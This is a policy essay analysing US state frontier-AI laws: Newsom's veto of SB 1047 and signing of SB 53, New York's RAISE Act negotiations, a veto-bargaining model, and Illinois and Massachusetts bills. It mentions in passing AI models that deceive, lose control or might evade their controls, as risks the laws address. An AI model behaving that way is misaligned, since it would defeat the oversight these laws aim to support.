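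The requests for a veto from Pelosi and eight House members probably mattered more for their political effect than for their analysis. Democrats dominated the legislature that passed the bill, so a veto meant Newsom would be rejecting his own party's work. After the requests, he could treat the dispute as one between Democrats, though nobody has shown that he gave their letters any particular weight.

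### Newsom's three reasons

Newsom (2024) accepted only part of the opponents' case in his veto message. He agreed with Wiener that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. He also rejected the claim that California had no role in regulating matters of national security, and wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did nothing. His three objections concerned the size of the models covered, their uses, and the evidence behind the bill.

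Newsom thought that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous or more so. The premise is reasonable. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) describe a 2022 experiment in which researchers changed an AI system for designing medicines to reward toxicity. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents. Such a specialised system would have been far below SB 1047's computing threshold.

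It's harder to see why leaving out small models was a reason to veto SB 1047. The veto left small models just as unregulated and left large ones unregulated too. Newsom later signed SB 53, which uses the same computing threshold and spares smaller companies the heaviest duties. He signed it even though the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations had objected in September 2025 that small developers could also build dangerous models, giving the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. So his concern about size in 2024 can't have been enough by itself to make him veto a bill.

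Newsom objected that SB 1047 ignored whether anyone used a model in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that it applied stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, replied in his newsletter, thezvi, that the bill's test was whether a model was safe to release, not what functions it performed, because users can put a general-purpose model to any use once it is released. He is surely right about weapons and cyberattacks. A model that can help someone make a pathogen is no safer because its developer sells it for customer service. Newsom's objection would apply much better to a law about biased or mistaken decisions.

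SB 53 doesn't distinguish between uses either. A large developer's framework has to cover the same model whether people use it to run a hospital or to plan dinner. Newsom's record on bills that do target particular uses is mixed. He wrote that he had signed over a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the 30 days before vetoing SB 1047, which supports his stated preference for such bills. But he later vetoed SB 7, a bill on automated firing and discipline.

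**Evidence.** Newsom would not accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI, by which he seems to have meant a study of what AI systems can do and how fast they are improving. Unlike his other complaints, this one distinguishes SB 1047 from SB 53, because SB 53 came after a report he had commissioned.

The evidence had not changed much between the two bills, but SB 53 required less of companies. In September 2025, committee staff still described the evidence on rogue or deceptive AI as small, though growing. California State Assembly staff had earlier interpreted the veto of SB 1047 as a response to the "evidence dilemma", the choice between acting too early and acting too late. If that was Newsom's worry, he could consistently veto a bill that made developers answer in court for unreasonable risks and sign one that mostly made them publish and report information.

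The same reading makes Newsom's other two objections more reasonable. Computing power is a crude measure of danger, which matters much more when crossing the threshold exposes a company to damages and injunctions than when it leads to paperwork. Newsom didn't put it this way, although his complaint about "stringent standards" comes close.

Others had raised all three objections before the veto. By their own account, the trade associations had made the argument about small models. Lofgren and Eshoo had complained about missing evidence. Anthropic had written that strategies for reducing risk were evolving rapidly, that regulation had to be adaptable, and that California could draw on guidance from the federal AI Safety Institute, and Newsom made all of these points a month later. The overlap suggests that he or his staff read the letters they received. It doesn't show whether the arguments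 persuaded him or he chose them to support a decision he had already made. He left out the two complaints that opponents had pressed hardest, about liability and open-source models.

### Li, Cuéllar and Chayes

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that three academics would help lead the state's work on AI guardrails. One of them, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, had been the best-known academic opponent of SB 1047. The other two were Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. Mowshowitz took the choice of Li as a sign that the investors had won, and expected Newsom to regulate particular uses of AI but not the development of frontier models.

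The final report of Governor Newsom's working group on frontier AI, published in June 2025, recommended publishing safety practices, reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and having outsiders evaluate models. The report compared AI developers with tobacco companies, which knew that smoking causes cancer and concealed it. It concluded from this comparison that companies have the best information about their own products and that policymakers need to see it.

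Wiener had not waited for them. The version of SB 53 that the Senate passed in May 2025 dealt mainly with whistleblowers and CalCompute, the two parts of SB 1047 that Lofgren and Eshoo had said they would support. The Assembly later added the duties to publish frameworks and report incidents, according to a California Legislature analysis. Senate support then dropped, probably in large part because senators were voting on a considerably larger bill.

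Several clauses of SB 53 follow the report closely, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection:

- The group advised policymakers to concentrate on marginal risk, meaning danger beyond what earlier technology such as search engines already created. SB 53 accordingly ignores harm from information that people can find elsewhere in much the same form.
- It recommended mandatory incident reports from developers alongside voluntary ones from users. Under SB 53, members of the public can report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, which must review developers' reports and may review the public's.
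- It wanted oversight of models that companies use only internally. Large developers must send the state summaries of those risks.
- It wanted a way to replace the metrics in a law as well as update the numbers. The Department of Technology's yearly review can recommend criteria based on what models can do, though only the legislature can adopt them.

Legislators went against the group's advice on company size. In its report, the group had cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's characteristics, partly because a small company can build a risky model and partly because a revenue test can catch a huge firm from another industry that is only experimenting with AI. The trade associations quoted this passage to Wiener. He could reply that smaller frontier developers still have some duties. But the associations had read the report correctly on this point, and the group's view was closer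 to Newsom's veto message than to the law he signed.

### The September 2025 amendments

In late August 2025 Wiener was negotiating with technology companies that opposed SB 53 while also trying to win over Newsom, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025). The results went into print on 5 September. Committee staff set out what had changed:

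| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | None |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million per violation |
| Revenue of a large developer | More than $100 million | More than $500 million |
| Critical safety incidents | Some counted without any harm | Theft of weights and loss of control count only if they cause death or injury |
| Risk assessments for internal use | Public | Confidential summaries to the state |
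| Updating who is covered | Attorney general, by regulation | Legislature, on the Department of Technology's advice |
| Whistleblower protection | Included contractors | Excludes contractors |
| False or misleading statements | Banned | Banned unless reasonable and made in good faith |
| City and county rules on frontier models | Not barred | Barred |

Every change in the table helps developers, but other changes added to their duties, such as a new requirement that large developers review their frameworks at least once a year. The removal of the audits is the hardest change to reconcile with the claim that SB 53 put the working group's report into law, because staff note that the audits had matched the group's emphasis on independent evaluation. Keeping the summaries confidential is easier to defend, because an assessment of how an unreleased model might evade its controls could help an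 attacker, and the state still sees it.

Anthropic welcomed the result. It told the committee that SB 53 followed the group's principle of "trust but verify" and avoided the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. This was a harsher view of SB 1047 than in 2024, when the company told Newsom that the bill was probably worth having. *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers* reports that a Meta spokesperson called SB 53 a step towards balanced regulation, and that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who had been sceptical of SB 1047, called it a victory for reasonable voices.

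The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association thanked Wiener for the amendments but still opposed the bill unless he amended it further. They wanted at least 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty, and more time to investigate an incident before reporting it. They also objected to a $1 million fine for what might be a paperwork error. That objection was unfair, because $1 million is the maximum and the amount depends on the violation's severity. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill outright.

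SB 53 still faced industry opposition when it reached Newsom, though far less than SB 1047 had. In both years, Wiener made concessions by rewriting his bill within about two weeks of the session's end. Amodei's complaint about timing therefore can't explain why Newsom vetoed one bill and signed the other.

### Why Newsom changed his answer

Many supporters of SB 1047 did not believe the veto message. Mowshowitz pointed out that Newsom had warned about the bill's chilling effect only weeks before he faulted it for not covering smaller models. He quoted Michael Cohen, another critic of the veto, who noted that Newsom could have told Wiener at any time if he wanted a broader bill. Mowshowitz could find only one person, Dean Ball, who thought any of the message was sincere.

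Newsom's conduct after the veto is the best evidence that his objections were sincere. He promised to find another way to regulate, convened a group, and signed a bill based largely on its report. If he had only wanted an excuse, he could have dropped the subject once the report was out. But SB 53 resolved neither his objection about model size nor his objection about how models are used, and he signed it without insisting that it do so. He may have meant his objection about evidence and added the others only to lengthen the list.

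Donors and lobbyists surely got a hearing from Newsom, but the evidence that they caused the veto is weak. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, an opinion piece published after the veto, notes that Andreessen Horowitz had hired Jason Kinney, a confidant of Newsom's, as a lobbyist. It adds that Ron Conway, a major Democratic donor close to both Newsom and Pelosi, reportedly lobbied hard against the bill. Conway held stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, among others. The article doesn't show what either man told Newsom, or that he acted on it. If they did influence him, outsiders can't tell whether they persuaded him or frightened him.

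Newsom signed SB 53 over the objections of several trade associations, so industry opposition doesn't always lead to a veto. But the industry's largest companies had mostly stopped fighting the bill by then, so the signing and the earlier veto of SB 1047 are both consistent with the theory that he signs whatever his donors will accept.

Newsom's presidential ambition explains less about his veto of SB 1047 than people suppose. He had good reason to sign the bill if he was courting voters, since it had majority support in the fairest poll, and reason to veto it if he was courting donors. Ambition therefore predicts the veto only if donors mattered more to him, which makes it a version of the lobbying theory. He also signed SB 53 a year later, when the 2028 election was closer.

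The remaining factor is how much the bill demanded of developers, which changed most between the two years. Geoffrey Hinton had praised SB 1047 as the kind of "legislation with real teeth" that AI needed, as quoted in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener. Wiener left most of the bill's strongest provisions out of SB 53, including the duty of care and the state's power to claim damages.

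The September amendments, which Encode said the governor's office had helped to shape, point the same way. If Newsom had still been worried about small models or risky uses, he could have sought to add them then, but the amendments made the bill less demanding. Encode didn't say which changes came from his office, so this evidence is only suggestive.

Newsom's veto message doesn't fit this explanation well, because it never mentioned liability and even called for "severe consequences for bad actors". Perhaps he didn't want to be on record as protecting large companies from lawsuits. Still, it seems most likely that he thought SB 1047 was too burdensome for the evidence available, and that lobbyists and fellow Democrats helped persuade him. On this view his doubts were sincere, though donors may have determined how much doubt was enough for a veto.

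Records of what Newsom's staff asked Wiener to change in the summer of 2024 would help to separate the explanations for the veto. If they asked him to cover smaller models or particular uses, the veto message was more sincere than its critics think. If they asked him to drop the attorney general's power to sue, that would suggest liability was the main objection. If they asked for nothing, no amendment was likely to save the bill, and the donors become a better explanation. A bill that imposed serious liability and rested on strong evidence of danger would also test the explanations, but Newsom is unlikely to face one before his term ends in January 2027.

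### A different kind of bill in Virginia

Governor Glenn Youngkin of Virginia, a Republican, vetoed an AI bill from a Democratic legislature on 24 March 2025, between Newsom's two decisions. Like Colorado's AI Act, House Bill 2094 covered systems that make or heavily influence important decisions about people, rather than frontier models as such. It applied to the businesses that used those systems as well as their developers. HB 2094 therefore regulated AI according to its use, which was roughly what Newsom had said SB 1047 failed to do.

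Youngkin vetoed it anyway. He objected, as Newsom had, that a rigid framework couldn't keep up with a fast-moving industry. He also feared the bill would hurt jobs and investment, and thought existing laws on discrimination and privacy already protected consumers, whereas Newsom had accepted that the state needed new rules. Youngkin thought the bill would burden small firms that had no compliance departments, while Newsom had faulted SB 1047 for leaving small models out.

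A legislator would have trouble satisfying both governors, because covering small developers invites Youngkin's objection and exempting them invites Newsom's. The complaint about rigidity is easier to address, and disclosure laws do so by letting each company write its own framework. Whether that would have satisfied Youngkin is unknown, because Virginia doesn't allow its governors consecutive terms and he left office in January 2026 without a second bill like Wiener's to decide on.

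## Veto threats as bargaining: New York's RAISE Act

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, six months after the legislature passed it, but only after legislators had agreed to rewrite most of it. The signing was a partial success for the bill's sponsors. It also shows how much a governor can change a bill through the power to veto it, even without using that power.

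Legislators who expect a veto they can't override have good reason to write a bill the governor will sign. The governor then gets a weaker bill without vetoing one. In *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining*, a review of research mainly on US presidents, Cameron and McCarty (2004) conclude that how often a president uses the veto doesn't measure how powerful it is.

### The rules in four states

Governors differ in how long they have to act on a bill, how many votes it takes to override their veto, and whether they can propose changes to a bill after it passes. The time limits in the table come mainly from the California State Capitol Museum's *Life cycle of a bill*, the New York State Senate's *Action by governor on legislative bills; reconsideration after veto* and, for Illinois, 50 Constitutions' *Veto Procedure*.

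| State | Time to act | If the governor does nothing | Votes to override | Changes after passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | 12 days, or about 30 at the end of a year's session | Bill becomes law | Two-thirds of each chamber | None |
| New York | 10 days, not counting Sundays; 30 days after final adjournment | Bill becomes law, but dies after final adjournment | Two-thirds of each chamber | Chapter amendments, by agreement |
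| Illinois | 60 days | Bill becomes law | Three-fifths of each chamber | Governor may return the bill with specific changes |
| Massachusetts | 10 days | Bill becomes law, unless the legislature has adjourned for good | Two-thirds of members present in each chamber | Governor may return the bill once with amendments |

New York's ten-day limit for signing or vetoing a bill is misleading, because the governor largely decides when the ten days begin. MultiState explains that, by custom, legislators hold a bill until she asks for it. In June 2023 they passed a ban on non-compete agreements, which stop employees from moving to a rival firm. Hochul waited until 22 December to ask for the bill, then vetoed it.

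The governors of Illinois and Massachusetts can openly propose changes to a bill. FiscalNote's *State by state guide to gubernatorial veto types* calls the Illinois version an amendatory veto. Legislators there can accept the governor's changes by a simple majority, but need three-fifths to override the governor. In Massachusetts, the governor can ask for amendments only once and must then sign or veto whatever the legislature sends back. California's governor must accept or reject a bill like SB 1047 as it stands, so any bargaining has to finish before the last floor vote.

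Overrides are rare where one party holds both the legislature and the governor's office. In California, where the last override was decades ago, legislators can choose not to vote on a veto, according to Capitol Weekly (2025). New York Focus' *Here’s Every Bill That Kathy Hochul Vetoed in 2025* (2025) describes overrides as "unheard of in Albany", although some 60 of the bills Hochul vetoed that year had passed unanimously. Overriding her would have meant a fight shortly before the yearly budget talks, in which she has the advantage. Legislators are more willing to override a governor of the other party. Illinois Democrats, with some Republican help, overrode Republican Governor Bruce Rauner's budget veto in 2017.

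Hochul uses her veto fairly often. In 2025 she vetoed 140 of the 856 bills legislators passed, or about 16%, with two still undecided when New York Focus published its count on 23 December. In about half of the vetoes she cited a lack of money. A frontier bill can avoid that objection if developers pay for their own supervision, as they now do in New York.

### A reasonable gamble that ends in a veto

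If a veto is so easy to foresee, it is odd that governors ever need to use one. The political scientist Charles Cameron studied this question for presidents in *Veto Bargaining* (2000), which analyses how they win concessions from a hostile Congress. His model builds on earlier work by Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal, and a few invented numbers are enough to show how it works.

In a simple model of veto bargaining, AI laws range in strictness from 0 (no law) to 10 (the strictest imaginable). The legislature wants 8, and a veto leaves the state at 0. Everyone prefers whichever outcome is closer to their own favourite. A governor who wants 3 is equally far from 0 and 6, so she will accept anything up to 6. A governor who wants 2 will accept only up to 4.

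If legislators know which governor they face, they pass a bill at 6 or 4, whichever she will accept, and she signs it. Her power to veto has still moved the bill two or four steps from what the legislature wanted, even though she never used it.

Now suppose that they don't know. Passing 4 is safe, since either governor will sign it, and it leaves the legislature four steps short of what it wants. Passing 6 leaves it only two steps short if the governor wants 3, but eight steps short if she wants 2 and vetoes the bill. If *p* is the chance that she wants 3, the average shortfall from passing 6 is

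2*p* + 8(1 − *p*) = 8 − 6*p*.

This is less than 4 only if *p* is greater than two-thirds. Legislators who put *p* at three-quarters should therefore pass 6, which gives an average shortfall of 3.5, though one time in four they will get a veto. Passing 6 is a sensible bet given what they know, even if a veto makes it look foolish afterwards. Cameron and McCarty give a general formula for the highest chance of the tougher governor at which the gamble is still worth taking, and with these numbers it also gives one-third.

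The model treats the legislature as one person and reduces a bill's fines, deadlines and definitions to a single number. It also leaves out the credit a politician gets for signing a popular bill, which matters a good deal in this case. Legislators occasionally pass a bill they know the governor will veto so that voters will blame her, and those vetoes don't result from misjudgement.

### What a threat can do

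A governor can try to change the legislature's estimate of what she wants before it settles on a text. But claims are easy to make, and a governor who wants 3 has a reason to exaggerate. She would sign 6 but would much prefer 4, which is only one step from her favourite, so she gains by sounding like the governor who wants 2.

Legislators know this, but a threat can still change what they pass. Cameron and McCarty describe a model by Steven Matthews in which threats carry some information because the most agreeable kind of executive has no reason to make one. Suppose legislators see a 40% chance that their governor wants 7.5, a 30% chance that she wants 3 and a 30% chance that she wants 2. Their best choice is to pass 6, which leaves them an average of 3.8 short of what they want. If she then threatens a veto, they can rule out 7.5, because a governor who wanted that would have welcomed a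 bill at 8 and said so. The other two possibilities are now equally likely, and the average shortfall from passing 6 rises to 5, so the legislature passes 4 instead.

The governor's threat has moved the bill by two steps, and if she really wanted 3, she was bluffing. Outsiders usually can't tell whether she was, because they never see what she would have done with the stricter bill.

A governor may even veto a bill she finds acceptable so that legislators make a better offer next time. This makes more sense for a governor who deals with the same legislators on 850 bills a year than it would if she bargained with them only once.

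### From June to December

Assembly member Alex Bores had cut back his own bill well before Hochul decided on it. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), he circulated a memo when he introduced the RAISE Act that listed four requirements for developers: have a safety plan, let a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major incidents. The third-party review and the employee protections were removed before the bill passed. Bores's office thought existing labour law already provided most of the employee protections. It is unknown whether the review was dropped because members disliked it or because someone expected Hochul to object.

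Both chambers passed the bill on 12 June 2025. Because the Senate passed it first, the legislature's rules let its sponsor have it held until the governor asked for it, and Hochul waited nearly six months to ask.

The delay helped Hochul. In June no state had a frontier AI law, so any alternative to the RAISE Act would have had to come from her own staff. After Newsom, a fellow Democratic governor, signed SB 53 in September, she had a finished text that developers would soon have to obey anyway. AI companies and start-ups were urging her to copy it, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*.

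On 9 December, Governor Kathy Hochul sent legislators a marked-up copy of the bill that replaced the whole Act with California's SB 53, with few changes. Sunday didn't count toward her deadline, so she had until 20 December to sign the bill, veto it or reach a deal.

Lapowsky broke the story in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*, citing two anonymous sources who had reviewed the redline. One of them said, "The message has been very clear: Take it or leave it." Both clearly disliked the proposal, so their description of its tone deserves some caution, but City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) gives the same account of its content. The talks then reached a stalemate. Hochul treated her text as her best offer, and the legislators could not accept a bill that weak.

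One of Lapowsky's sources saw little difference between signing the rewritten bill and vetoing it. That was an exaggeration, since even a copy of SB 53 would have let New York's attorney general sue. But the large developers were about to face the same duties in California, and people in New York could read any framework a company published to comply with California's law.

This changes the numbers in Cameron's model. If SB 53 counts as 3, a veto in New York would have left the public at about 3 rather than 0, so Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes had almost nothing to lose by refusing an offer of 3. But Hochul had an election coming, the bill had strong support in the polls, and she wanted to present New York as a leader on AI. A veto would have lost her that support and the chance to show leadership, which probably explains why her best offer was not final.

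California's law, SB 53, also limited how much they could win. Suppose 0 means no law and higher numbers mean stricter rules. A governor who wants 4 will accept anything up to 8 if the alternative is no law, but only up to 5 if the alternative is already 3. Supporters of SB 53 had described it as a floor for other states to build on, but in New York it also gave a reluctant governor less reason to accept stricter rules.

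### What Hochul removed and what the sponsors won back

The table sets the Act as the legislature passed it beside Hochul's opening proposal and the final law.

| Subject | Passed in June 2025 | Hochul's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Banned | Not banned | Not banned |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
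| Theft of model weights | Reportable if it raises the risk of critical harm | Reportable only after death or injury | Reportable only after death or injury |
| Deadline for reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Certainty needed before reporting | Reasonable belief | Incident has definitely happened | Reasonable belief |
| Who bears the main duties | Developers that spent over $100 million on training computation | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | Developers with over $500 million in revenue |
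| Distilled models | Covered | Not specifically covered | Not specifically covered |
| Dedicated state office | None | None | Created, with power to make rules |

The sponsors recovered the 72-hour deadline, part of the fine for repeat offenders and some firmer wording. For example, a developer must describe how it "handles" a risk, not just how it "approaches" one, as Hochul had proposed. The office in the Department of Financial Services was not in the June version, which would have sent reports to the attorney general. Bores said the result proved that SB 53 "is not the ceiling on AI safety".

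The RAISE Act's sponsors lost more than they saved. The 72-hour reporting deadline is much weaker because the theft of a model now triggers it only if someone is hurt. Gounardes had seen that flaw in California's law, SB 53, and had drafted the RAISE Act to avoid it, according to his communications director, Billy Richling. San Francisco Public Press found that 12 lines copied from SB 53 undid his work. "We could not get them to see our point of view on that," Gounardes said of Hochul's office.

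The switch from training costs to revenue could exempt a young developer that raises billions from investors and trains a very capable model while earning little. It could also exempt Chinese developers, which tend to have lower revenue. MultiState believes both tests cover the most advanced developers. That seems true of the leading American companies, but a company with little revenue could still build the next dangerous model.

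One change made the law broader, because the casualty threshold fell from 100 people to just over 50.

In the message she published on signing, Hochul complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). This is a fair criticism of a ban on "unreasonable risk". It doesn't explain why she wanted to cut the fines by 90%, or why a company should not have to report stolen weights until someone was hurt, because the bill was already specific on both points.

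### Hochul's fundraising

While the bill awaited her decision, Hochul raised campaign money from people on both sides of it. On 3 October 2025 Bores co-hosted a fundraiser for her at a Manhattan restaurant, where AI experts and software engineers helped raise nearly $250,000. She later travelled to San Francisco to raise more, with help from Ron Conway, a backer of Leading the Future, and Julie Samuels, who runs the industry group Tech:NYC. San Francisco Public Press, citing New York Times reports for both events, notes that both groups had lobbied against the Act.

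These events show that each side could get Hochul's attention, but not that either side's money decided the outcome. Her spokesperson, Kristin Devoe, told Lapowsky that donations have no impact on government decisions. Any governor's office would say that, so the sums are better evidence. Hochul went on to air $30 million of advertisements in her re-election campaign, according to WXXI News' *Kathy Hochul re-elected New York governor, defeats Bruce Blakeman* (2026), and Bores's event was worth less than 1% of that.

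Hochul had more reason to worry about what a hostile super PAC might spend against her. In 2022 she had beaten the Republican Lee Zeldin by only 6 points, and he had benefited from millions in outside spending. Leading the Future began advertising against Bores the same week she sent her redline. One of Lapowsky's sources said, "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her." The source was guessing and was unhappy with her proposal, and nobody has produced a message or a witness to support the claim. The timing is also weak evidence, because her lawyers must have started on the redline before the advertisements appeared.

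The text of Hochul's proposal does not show that donors dictated it. Tech:NYC reportedly told legislators that it preferred some of the RAISE Act's language to SB 53's, and the proposal did not follow those preferences. It did give the large AI companies the matching rules they wanted in New York and California, but a governor who simply disliked making New York stricter than other states would have produced the same text.

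Some evidence suggests that Hochul is such a governor. That month she also vetoed a bill to repair a law on the hidden owners of companies, which she had championed two years earlier. Business groups had lobbied against the bill, and she objected that it would impose duties "not required under federal law". Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs a Wave of Tech Legislation in NY* (2025) describes her as having long steered between what labour unions want and what trade associations want. This habit can explain her handling of the RAISE Act without reference to donations, although donors may have influenced the habit.

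### Why chapter amendments lead to weaker laws and fewer vetoes

In Cameron's model, the legislature writes the bill and the governor can only accept or refuse it. In New York, the governor can also propose her own changes, which legislators pass as chapter amendments after she has signed the bill.

Suppose again that the governor wants 3, and that the legislature has passed a bill at 8. In California she would veto it and the state would stay at 0. In New York she can offer to sign if legislators amend the bill down to 3. They want 8, but 3 is closer to 8 than 0 is, so if they believe she won't go higher, they should accept, and the amended bill becomes law.

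However, she can also ask for changes to a bill she would otherwise have signed. If the legislature passes a bill at 6, a California governor with these views must accept it or get nothing, while a New York governor can ask for 3. Legislators can hold out, because she too would rather have 4 or 5 than no law, so the result may fall anywhere between 3 and 6. But it will rarely be stricter than the bill a well-informed legislature could have passed if she couldn't ask for changes.

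Hochul's record is consistent with a trade-off between amendments and vetoes. New York Focus' *Here's Every Bill That Kathy Hochul Vetoed in 2024* (2025) reported that in 2021, her first year, she vetoed fewer than 60 of nearly 900 bills and negotiated amendments to more than 150. In 2025 she vetoed 140 and amended 88. In both years she vetoed or amended about a quarter of the bills she received. The comparison is only suggestive, because the bills differed from year to year and she had only just taken office in 2021.

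Diluting a bill is also politically easier than vetoing it. A veto makes news and gives the bill's supporters someone to blame. With a chapter amendment, the governor and the sponsors can celebrate the signing together in December, and the weaker text follows when fewer people are watching. When Hochul signed the RAISE Act, the sponsors' statement that day did not mention that they had agreed to rewrite it, according to San Francisco Public Press. Lawyers and lobbyists would have known anyway. The New York City Bar Association's *Governor Wraps Up Year-End Bill Actions* (2025) explains that when the governor attaches an approval memo to a bill she signs, amendments will follow in the next session.

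Legislators could take the governor's signature and then refuse to pass the amendments, since no law or rule compels them to keep the bargain. But according to MultiState, no legislature has dared to break such a bargain. Doing so would put her next budget and several hundred other bills at risk.

The RAISE Act shows how tempting this could be. The amending bill ran to 455 lines, more than twice the length of the law it was replacing. If it had failed, the original Act would have taken effect on 19 March 2026 with its release ban and $30 million fines. Richling had said that the legislature would not be doing its job if it missed that date. The amending law came on 27 March, so the stricter Act may have been in force on paper for about a week, unless legislators backdated the change, as they often do with chapter amendments. The amending law also delayed developers' duties until January 2027.

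In 2024, Newsom told the public that he wanted some law on frontier AI but not SB 1047. A New York governor in that position could have signed the bill on condition that legislators removed the parts she disliked. If Newsom had been able to do the same, California might have had something like SB 53 a year sooner, and SB 1047's supporters would have lost the chance to say that he had vetoed it.

### Who holds the veto in 2027

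Democrats won the governorships of all four states in November 2026. Hochul won a second full term against Bruce Blakeman, a Republican county executive, as CBS News (2026) projected. Some of her advertising promoted her push to pause data centre construction, so she evidently thinks that resisting the AI industry over electricity and land wins votes, but this doesn't commit her to any position on catastrophic risk. Gounardes has said he will try again to change the definition of a reportable incident, which Hochul previously refused to do.

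The day after JB Pritzker won a third term as governor of Illinois, he published 200 recommendations for Congress, including some on regulating AI, according to CBS News' *Day after winning 3rd term as Illinois governor, JB Pritzker announces 200-point national agenda* (2026). In Massachusetts, which re-elected Governor Maura Healey, Boston 25 News' *2026 Mass. midterm election* (2026) reports that the leaders of her own party in the legislature had blocked her plan to suspend the state gas tax and ignored her calls to pass other priority bills before the election. Legislators used to defying a governor may take her veto threats less seriously than New York's legislators take Hochul's.

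Democrats took six governorships from Republicans and now hold 30, their first majority since 2011, according to Lau and colleagues. They also gained full control of government in six more states. Frontier AI bills should be easier to pass in those states, but governors may still not sign them. The governors who vetoed SB 1047 and rewrote the RAISE Act were Democrats, as were the bills' sponsors.

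Of the four states, only California will have a new governor. Xavier Becerra beat the Republican Steve Hilton and will succeed Newsom, who could not run again, CBS News reported. Becerra was once the state's attorney general, the official who now enforces SB 53, but he campaigned mostly on the cost of living and gave little idea of how strict a frontier bill he would accept. Legislators will have to guess, and California has no chapter amendments to soften a bill he finds too strict.

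## Illinois, Massachusetts and California in 2026: AI companies on opposite sides

Most of the large developers that took a side on SB 1047 wanted no bill at all. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic backed rival bills in Illinois, agreed on a compromise there, and then lobbied against each other in Massachusetts.

When AI companies disagree about a bill, legislators can learn more from a hearing. If every company calls a duty unworkable, legislators have little way to check, but checking is much easier when one company offers to comply. Legislators who care what business thinks can also cite a developer whichever way they vote. In the survey by Jacobson and colleagues, these were especially Republicans. The drawback is that debate tends to narrow to the texts that some company likes, so a provision no developer will defend, such as SB 1047's duty of care, easily drops out.

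### Illinois: a liability shield or an audit

OpenAI supported SB 3444, Senator Bill Cunningham's proposal to shield developers from liability for the largest disasters. Anthropic called it "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability", according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes*. Anthropic testified instead for SB 3261, which would have required developers to have their safety and child protection plans independently audited and to report serious incidents to the attorney general.

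Anthropic's phrase overstated the shield, since a reckless developer would still have been liable. But the shield was broad. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) notes that it covered harms including the use of AI to develop biological and nuclear weapons, which are among the main dangers frontier bills address. In its statement to CBS News, OpenAI praised safety frameworks and penalties like those in California and New York, but didn't explain why a careless developer should be immune.

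The shield was also badly timed, because prosecutors in Florida were investigating whether ChatGPT had helped a student accused of killing two people at Florida State University. SB 3444 would not have covered a shooting on that scale, but few politicians would want to explain that while defending immunity for AI companies.

Both bills needed a full Senate vote by 15 May. Two days before the deadline, Senator Mary Edly-Allen announced a rewritten SB 315. It combined disclosure rules like California's and New York's with a yearly audit, and left out the shield. OpenAI endorsed it the same week, according to *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (Bordelon, 2026).

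Both companies could accept the result. Anthropic got audits, though only of how developers handle catastrophic risk. OpenAI lost the liability shield but got a third large state with nearly the same rules. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, told Bordelon that this was his aim. Losing the shield may not have mattered much, because it had not reached a floor vote days before its deadline and probably would not have passed. The later amendment stating that SB 315 creates no civil liability should have reassured OpenAI, though it did not give the company immunity from ordinary lawsuits.

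Of the four parties behind the May amendments, Senate Republicans probably wanted the clearer rules on who may audit, since their leader had complained about that. The state's emergency management agency had an obvious interest in the new fees. Shaw Local doesn't report which changes the other two, Anthropic and the Secure AI Project, wanted.

The amendments did not satisfy TechNet. Its representative, Ninia Linero, told senators on 20 May that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certifications. Auditors would have less to decide than she implied, because they check whether a developer has followed its own framework. Still, deciding whether a company has "substantially" kept a vague promise takes judgement. The American Innovators Network objected that Illinois was going further than the first two states. Neither group persuaded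 many legislators. The Senate passed the bill 52–5, with only Republicans against, and the House passed it 110–0.

### Why Pritzker signed without a fight

JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July without the public bargaining that Hochul went through in New York. His administration's emergency management agency had put its requests to legislators before the bill passed, so he had less reason to demand changes afterwards. Under Illinois law he could have returned the bill with specific changes, but he didn't.

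No major AI developer was known to be asking Pritzker for a veto. OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed the bill before it passed (Zimmermann, 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*), and Anthropic sent representatives to the signing. A veto would also have set him against almost the entire legislature in an election year, while signing let him criticise Congress and the president for doing nothing.

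Newsom faced a different situation in 2024, when Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed SB 1047. But SB 315 also demanded far less than SB 1047, so the Illinois case can't show whether company support or the weaker requirements made the difference. Massachusetts may provide better evidence, because the companies there disagree about a bill that goes further than any enacted law.

### Massachusetts: from a study to a duty

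Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project called Illinois's SB 315 a huge step forward, but told WTOP that outsiders should judge the risk itself as well as whether a developer follows its own framework. Massachusetts senators voted for outside review of the risk itself 17 days after Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois bill.

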